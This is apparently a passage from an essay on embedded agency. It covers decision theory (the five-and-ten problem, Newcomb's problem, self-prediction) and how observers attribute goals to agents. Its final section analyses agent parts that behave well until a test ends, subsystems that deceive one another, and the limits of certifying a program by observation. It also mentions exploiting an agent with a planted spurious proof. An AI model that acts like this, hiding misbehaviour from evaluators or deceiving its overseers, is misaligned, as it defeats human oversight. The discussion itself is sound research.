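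Exact ties are another weak point. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if she expects exactly the same payoff from heads as from tails. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that with tiny random changes to the payoffs, the ties almost always disappear and the players don't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this partly because their class of games is countable, which rules out arbitrary changes. The oracle also fills in answers for programs that never finish, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make the expected payoffs exactly equal. So the equilibrium seems to rely on a precision that no real pair of players has.

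### Agents with hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its model of its own policy separate from its model of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a universe $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for what it perceives. With starting weights $w(\lambda)$, the agent gives a history $h$ the probability

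$$\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h).$$

The agent derives both a self-model and an environment model from this single distribution. The self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, is the probability that the agent will take action $a$ next, and the environment model, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, is the probability that it will then perceive $e$.

When an agent uses the same hypotheses to predict its own actions and the rest of the world, its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two sweeping robots from the same factory work in separate rooms. A universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs, so a robot that prefers simple hypotheses will favour the first. When it sees itself turn back at a wet floor, it has some reason to expect that the other robot will do the same. A model that treated the robot as separate from its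 environment could easily leave out this connection. The next section discusses whether the robot should also use such evidence in deciding what to do.

This agent would have AIXI's problem if its hypotheses were ordinary programs, because none of them would describe a universe that contained the agent. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by extending reflective oracles. They also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult, and they prove that it exists. Such agents can model one another consistently, but they are still idealizations that start by considering every computable universe.

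Even a consistent model can be badly wrong about actions that the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy the best response and that nothing that happens will ever contradict. For example, a robot that never leaves its corner may believe that leaving would be catastrophic, and it never sees evidence against this because it stays there. Meulemans and colleagues think an agent needs to explore to correct such beliefs, and that the value it expects from new information is often not enough to outweigh the disaster it fears.

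The same theorem limits what an observer can infer about such an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour. She can interpret the robot in the corner as wanting a clean floor but being afraid to move, or as wanting only to stay where it is. She can distinguish the two by showing it convincing evidence that the floor outside is safe and seeing whether it comes out.

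## Deciding inside the world and judging the decision from outside

The robot might leave its corner if it had convincing evidence that the floor is safe. But an agent that can reason about its own program may hold a misleading belief about an action it never takes, and if it has a valid proof of that belief, no evidence will correct it. The standard example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

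### The five-and-ten problem

In the version that Demski and Garrabrant give, two short programs make up the whole world. The agent, $A$, takes one of the bills and cares only about how much money it gets. The universe, $U$, pays out whatever the agent takes, so $U() = 5$ if $A() = 5$ and $U() = 10$ if $A() = 10$. The agent knows the text of both programs, which it can do by the same trick as a quine. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

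$$[A() = 5 \rightarrow U() = x] \;\wedge\; [A() = 10 \rightarrow U() = y],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This design is less safe than it looks. Nobody would expect to find a proof that the five pays more, but the arrow stands for the "if" of ordinary logic, and such a sentence is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent in fact takes the five, then "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true.

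Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. The search will find the proof, if it goes on long enough.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
4. The universe will pay 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
5. The agent won't take the ten, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
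6. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. The agent has just proved that conditional, so a proof of $P$ exists. The agent finds it and takes the five.

This surprising theorem has a short informal proof. Let $S$ be a sentence that says "if $S$ has a proof, then $P$ is true". Suppose $S$ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that $S$ has a proof, and by combining this with $S$ it can prove $P$. We already know that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. So if $S$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This is what $S$ says, so we have proved $S$, and $P$ follows.

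Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of $P$ spurious, although it contains no logical mistake. The agent takes the five because it has proved $P$, and $P$ is true because the agent takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a sentence may have a proof that the agent's own search never finds. This is a fair point about step 2, and the result holds only for an agent that searches long enough. A reply in the same discussion says that the core of the problem concerns how to understand the agent's reasoning in the world where it takes the five, whichever algorithm it uses. *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* retells the problem with a car that chooses the slower route. One reader there explains that the agent doesn't have to simulate itself without end, because its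 search only loops through possible proofs up to some length and checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from someone else, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof in favour of a bad action, and the agent will take that action.

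### Repairs that partly work

The agent could instead look for any proof of what each action yields, then take the action that yields more. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the ten, because the outcomes in this universe are easy to prove. But in a universe that is harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer and the spurious proof is hardly any longer, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

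Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either. An agent that is certain to take the five can't work out what the ten would probably pay, because the usual formula gives

$$P(\text{gets } 10 \mid \text{takes the ten}) = \frac{P(\text{gets } 10 \text{ and takes the ten})}{P(\text{takes the ten})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A little uncertainty makes the formula usable, but the answer may still be a bad guide. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and thinks that only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could make it go right. It expects that if it went right it would be insane, and that insanity would have many other bad consequences, so it keeps left. The agent has a good estimate of what happens to damaged agents, but it needed to know what was down the right-hand path.

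It could find out by occasionally going right at random. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. A random action can also have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Suppose someone applying to be a security guard knows that the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft may not hurt her chances, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may forgive a single lapse. But if she stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this and turn her down.

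*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another remedy, in which the agent defies proofs about its own action. Suppose the agent takes the ten whenever it finds a proof that it will take the five. If it had a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing, it could use that and the text of the universe program to prove that it won't take the ten. It would then take the ten, so its system would have proved something false. A reliable system never does this, so the spurious proof can't exist. The remedy prevents the self-fulfilling proof, but it doesn't help the applicant decide what would follow if she were a thief.

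### The escape argument

An observer who watches the agent take the five doesn't have to take either bill herself. This suggests an argument that attributing goals from outside avoids the whole difficulty:

1. The difficulty arises because the agent has to choose by reasoning about what would happen if it took each action.
2. An observer who attributes a goal to the agent doesn't choose for it.
3. So attributing a goal is free of the difficulty.

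The first premise is only partly right. Once the observer has seen the agent take the five, the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true for her too, simply because its first half is false. If she judged the agent by that sentence, she would wrongly conclude that it had made the best choice for an agent that wants money. She can avoid this mistake by replacing the agent in the universe program with one that always takes the ten, and seeing that the universe then pays ten. But only the agent has to deal with conclusions that can make themselves true, because nothing the observer proves affects which bill the agent takes.

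The second premise is true of someone watching a crab, but becomes doubtful when the agent describes itself or responds to hearing the observer's prediction.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. To say that an action shows a desire for money, the observer has to know what someone who wanted money would do. So she needs a decision theory to judge the choice, even though she doesn't have to make it. Dennett's intentional stance, the calculation by Orseau and colleagues and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) all rely on some rule for deciding which action is best.

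For a mouse and a piece of cheese, the main decision theories agree on the best action, so the observer needn't say which theory she is using. The theories can disagree when something in the environment predicts or copies the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

In the best-known disagreement, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the clear one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice an agent makes.

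Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so

$$\begin{aligned} \text{one box:}\quad & 0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000,\\ \text{both boxes:}\quad & 0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000. \end{aligned}$$

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The predictor has finished its work, and nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box. If $q$ is the probability that the million is already there, then

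$$\begin{aligned} \text{one box:}\quad & \$1{,}000{,}000\,q,\\ \text{both boxes:}\quad & \$1{,}000{,}000\,q + \$1{,}000. \end{aligned}$$

Taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $q$ is.

Suppose an observer sees the agent take only the opaque box. If she judges it by evidential decision theory, it looks like a sensible agent that wants money. If she judges it by causal decision theory, an agent that wanted money would have taken the extra \$1,000 too. She then has to say that the agent wants something else, such as to look trusting, that it oddly believes its choice can change what is in the box, or that it made a mistake. If the agent takes both boxes instead, it looks sensible by causal decision theory, but by evidential decision theory it seems to have given up an expected \$979,000.

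MEG makes the dependence easy to measure. For an agent that always takes one box, the score for the goal of money is 1 bit if the observer calculates the utility of each action evidentially. If she calculates it causally, the agent is best described as avoiding money, and its score is −1 bit under the optional rule that gives negative scores to agents that do worse than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG assumes a single agent. This objection seems to me strongest here, because the predictor's decision affects what the agent gets. They add that a measure will fail to predict what the agent does next if it is based on a model that doesn't capture the decision problem.

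### More observations or a weaker standard

Further experiments can rule out some of the interpretations. Suppose the observer repeats the game with less accurate predictors and tells the agent how accurate each one is. An evidential agent that wants money should take one box when the accuracy is above 50.05% and both boxes when it is below. An agent that simply dislikes the clear box will leave it alone even when the predictor does no better than chance. An agent that follows causal decision theory and wants money will take both boxes at every accuracy.

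Before the predictor examines the agent, the observer can also offer the agent a device that locks it into taking one box. A causal agent that wants money should be willing to pay up to \$979,000 for the device, because locking itself in causes the predictor to expect one box. An evidential agent that already expects to take one box has no use for the device.

But neither experiment rules out the interpretation with the odd belief. Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory and believes that its choice causes the earlier prediction, with the same reliability that the predictor has. It will then value each action as an evidential agent does, so it will make the same choices at every level of accuracy and will also refuse the device. An observer can construct such a belief for any evidential agent, much as she could trade preferences against errors. She can't tell from the agent's choices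 alone which interpretation is right, but she might ask the agent what it thinks about time or look for the belief inside it.

She could adopt a weaker standard and say that an agent wants money if at least one serious decision theory recommends what it did for someone who wants money. Both choices meet this standard, so she can no longer predict from "it wants money" which boxes the agent will take. It is better to attribute a decision theory along with the goal, as in "it wants money and chooses evidentially". Tests with lower accuracy or the locking device could show this claim to be wrong, provided that she is willing to assume the agent has ordinary beliefs about time.

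Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but copies of a program are common. The two sweeping robots from the same factory, discussed earlier, might share a power supply. Each could charge slowly or fast, but fast charging would leave less power for the other. The table shows how many square metres of its own floor a robot cleans in a day.

| | Other robot charges slowly | Other robot charges fast |
|---|---|---|
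| Charges slowly | 80 | 50 |
| Charges fast | 90 | 60 |

Under causal decision theory, a robot that wants only its own floor clean should charge fast, because this gains it ten square metres whatever the other robot does. Under evidential decision theory, it should charge slowly if it knows that the other robot runs the same program, because then either both will charge slowly and clean 80 square metres each, or both will charge fast and clean 60. An observer who sees both robots charging slowly may therefore describe them as selfish robots that reason evidentially, or as robots that reason causally and care about each other's floors.

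In this case she can test this by replacing one robot with a different make whose behaviour is unrelated. The selfish evidential robot should then charge fast, while one that aims to maximise the total area cleaned should still charge slowly.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a robot might think it controls both machines or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. One idea is that it fully controls exact copies of itself and has less control over agents that resemble it less, but nobody has worked out how control should depend on the degree of resemblance.

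It can also matter when the observer evaluates a choice. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice receives a high or low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob, who can reason very well about how she plays. Bob then gives his honest probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she gets a low card and shows it, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing. If she always hides her card, $p$ is one half and she loses 25 cents, so an observer who sees her hide a low card may think that she has made a mistake or likes secrets. But if she always showed low cards, hiding a card would reveal that it was high and cost her a dollar. Before the deal, hiding every card is the better policy, because it loses 25 cents on average, while showing low cards loses 50.

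Updateless decision theory recommends whatever would have seemed wisest beforehand, so by this theory Alice is right to hide the low card. The theory assumes that her earlier self could foresee every situation, which is unrealistic for an agent smaller than its world.

### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

An observer who has watched many rounds of Newcomb's problem can say that the agent will probably take one box. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent can give its own choice a probability while still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn thought almost anyone would find it absurd for a person to assign probabilities to things under their own control, and Isaac Levi summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

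Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose a diner who prefers red wine to white is choosing between them, and someone offers her a bet that pays \$10 if she orders red. She can choose to take the bet and order red together, so she gains by paying any price below \$10 for it. If her probability for an event is the rate at which she would bet on it, she must be certain of ordering red. But on Levi's view, someone who is certain of this no longer has white as an option, so a theory of rational choice has no alternatives to compare.

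He therefore concludes that she shouldn't use such probabilities to work out the value of her options. He accepts that she could hold them without contradicting herself, but says they would be useless to her when she deliberates.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, criticises arguments of this kind. He says that if the diner has any doubt about what she will order, she should be wary of paying the full \$10 for a bet on which she can at best break even. Levi replies that the diner controls both the bet and the order, and that if she can't be sure of carrying out her choice, she isn't facing the decision he described.

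Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether. The diner is surely more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to order both than to drink a shot of petrol. She can make these comparisons while she is still deciding. She may also be certain she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. Even if she is sure she won't order white, she is still able to order it.

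Hájek also argues that the missing probabilities would spread. If a man deciding between Italy and Iraq for his holiday believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying either. Newcomb's problem gives another case. If $p$ is the agent's probability of taking one box, the probability that the million is there is

$$q = 0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1-p).$$

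An agent that thinks the million is 70% likely to be there is therefore committed to a probability of about 70% for taking one box. If it can't have a probability for its own choice, it can't have one for what is in the box. The causal argument still holds, because it works for every value of $q$. The evidential calculation needs only the probability of the million given each choice, but the usual definition of that probability divides by the probability of the choice.

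Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of the dispute is about words. Nobody finds it mysterious that an airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. They suggest that someone making up her mind likewise has no settled view of what she will do, because she is still updating it. An opponent can reply that her earlier view is still stored somewhere, as the airport may have a record of the previous time. Liu and Price accept this and let people decide whether to call the stored view a credence.

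Liu and Price also see a deeper difference between the agent and the observer. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks you at breakfast whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast. If she is asking about tomorrow, you can answer the second question from your past habits, but if she is asking about today, you can normally answer it only by deciding whether to have toast. Another guest can predict your order from your habits in either case. A phone in your pocket could too, but Liu and Price don't count its prediction as yours, because the phone isn't responsible for what you decide.

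This makes the disagreement with James Joyce smaller than it looks. He describes a partly formed intention as a belief about what one will do, so on his account a deliberating agent has such beliefs. But he also says that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. Hájek's objections show that an agent can assign a probability to its own choice, but they don't count against this narrower rule. Vavova similarly argues that Hájek has overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis.

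The agent on the left-hand path breaks Joyce's rule. An observer who knows that it nearly always goes left has good reason to predict that it will again, but that likelihood gives the agent no reason to go left. An evidential agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to break the rule, because it uses each possible choice as evidence about the box and doesn't favour a choice for being likely. The remedy that makes an agent defy proofs about itself does something close to what Levi wants, since it prevents the agent from ruling out an option before choosing.

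### When the agent hears the prediction

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes a different claim, that it isn't always possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent uses no randomness. The claim is easiest to understand when the agent hears the prediction. If the agent always does the opposite of what the observer announces, like the road builders with their map, any prediction she announces will be false. She can write the correct prediction in her notebook only if the agent doesn't see it.

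An agent that goes along with some predictions has a different weakness, because the predictor can influence it by choosing what to say. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the agent can still choose its responses to its own advantage.

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is never wrong and must announce its prediction before the agent chooses. "One box" then means that the million is there, and "both" means that the opaque box is empty. The agent can respond in four ways:

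| If it hears "one box" | If it hears "both" | Announcements that can be true | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | "One box" | \$1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | "Both" | \$1,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Either | \$1,000,000 or \$1,000, as the predictor prefers |
| Takes both | Takes one | Neither | The game can't take place |

The agent in the top row does best, getting the million because it would take the opaque box alone even after hearing that the box was empty. If an observer tested this by falsely announcing "both" when the box really was empty, she would see the agent leave with nothing when it could have had \$1,000. She could easily conclude that it doesn't care about money. She has to know how it responds to each announcement before she can see that its responses are the most profitable available.

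### Successors and parts

An embedded agent may also change. Suppose the sweeping robot can replace its program with a cleverer one that takes any action it has proved safe. The robot can't foresee every action the new program will take, so it tries to prove in general that whatever the new program proves is true. If the new program uses the same proof system, Löb's theorem prevents this, because the robot can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" only for sentences $P$ that it can already prove. A system that could prove this about every sentence could prove every sentence, including the false ones.

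An observer can compare the two programs without solving this problem, by running both in the same workshops and checking whether "it wants the floor clean" predicts each of them well. She can't infer from these trials how the new program will behave in situations that only a cleverer program could bring about. She also needs to decide what counts as keeping the same goal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, and a drug that makes people want nothing but more of it. If the machine gives the person the drug, "it does what the person wants" is still an accurate description. The observer will see a problem only if she specifies that the goal concerns the preferences the person had before taking the drug.

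Demski and Garrabrant treat an agent's future self as just another part of its environment, so for them, building a successor that shares one's goals isn't deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same. An observer can treat the old and new programs as one agent that has learned something or as two agents. Her choice will affect whether she says a goal has changed, but it won't give the old program a reason to trust the new one.

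Parts of a single agent can also have different goals. An agent that builds houses might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs. As long as every house needs stairs, the goal of building houses predicts the whole agent's behaviour well, and no conflict is visible. An observer could test for one by asking for a bungalow, which needs no stairs, and checking whether the agent builds them anyway. If she can find the stair-building part, she could also draw a boundary around it and attribute a separate goal to it.

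A part that understands the test may behave well until the test is over. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show how little an observer can learn by watching alone. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and printing a single 0 would be a disaster. Of all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one prints the most 1s first. To be sure that an unknown program of that length will never print a 0, an observer who can't read it would have to watch it print more 1s than that. This number grows faster with program length than any function a computer could calculate, so for all but very short programs the observer would never finish.

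The parts may also mislead one another. In a simplified design, one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses them to measure how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, deceiving the first may become easier for it than doing well. An observer who attributes one set of beliefs and one goal to the whole agent will probably describe it as badly informed about its own success. She can discover the deception only by treating the parts as separate agents, which Demski and Garrabrant admit isn't very realistic for most systems.
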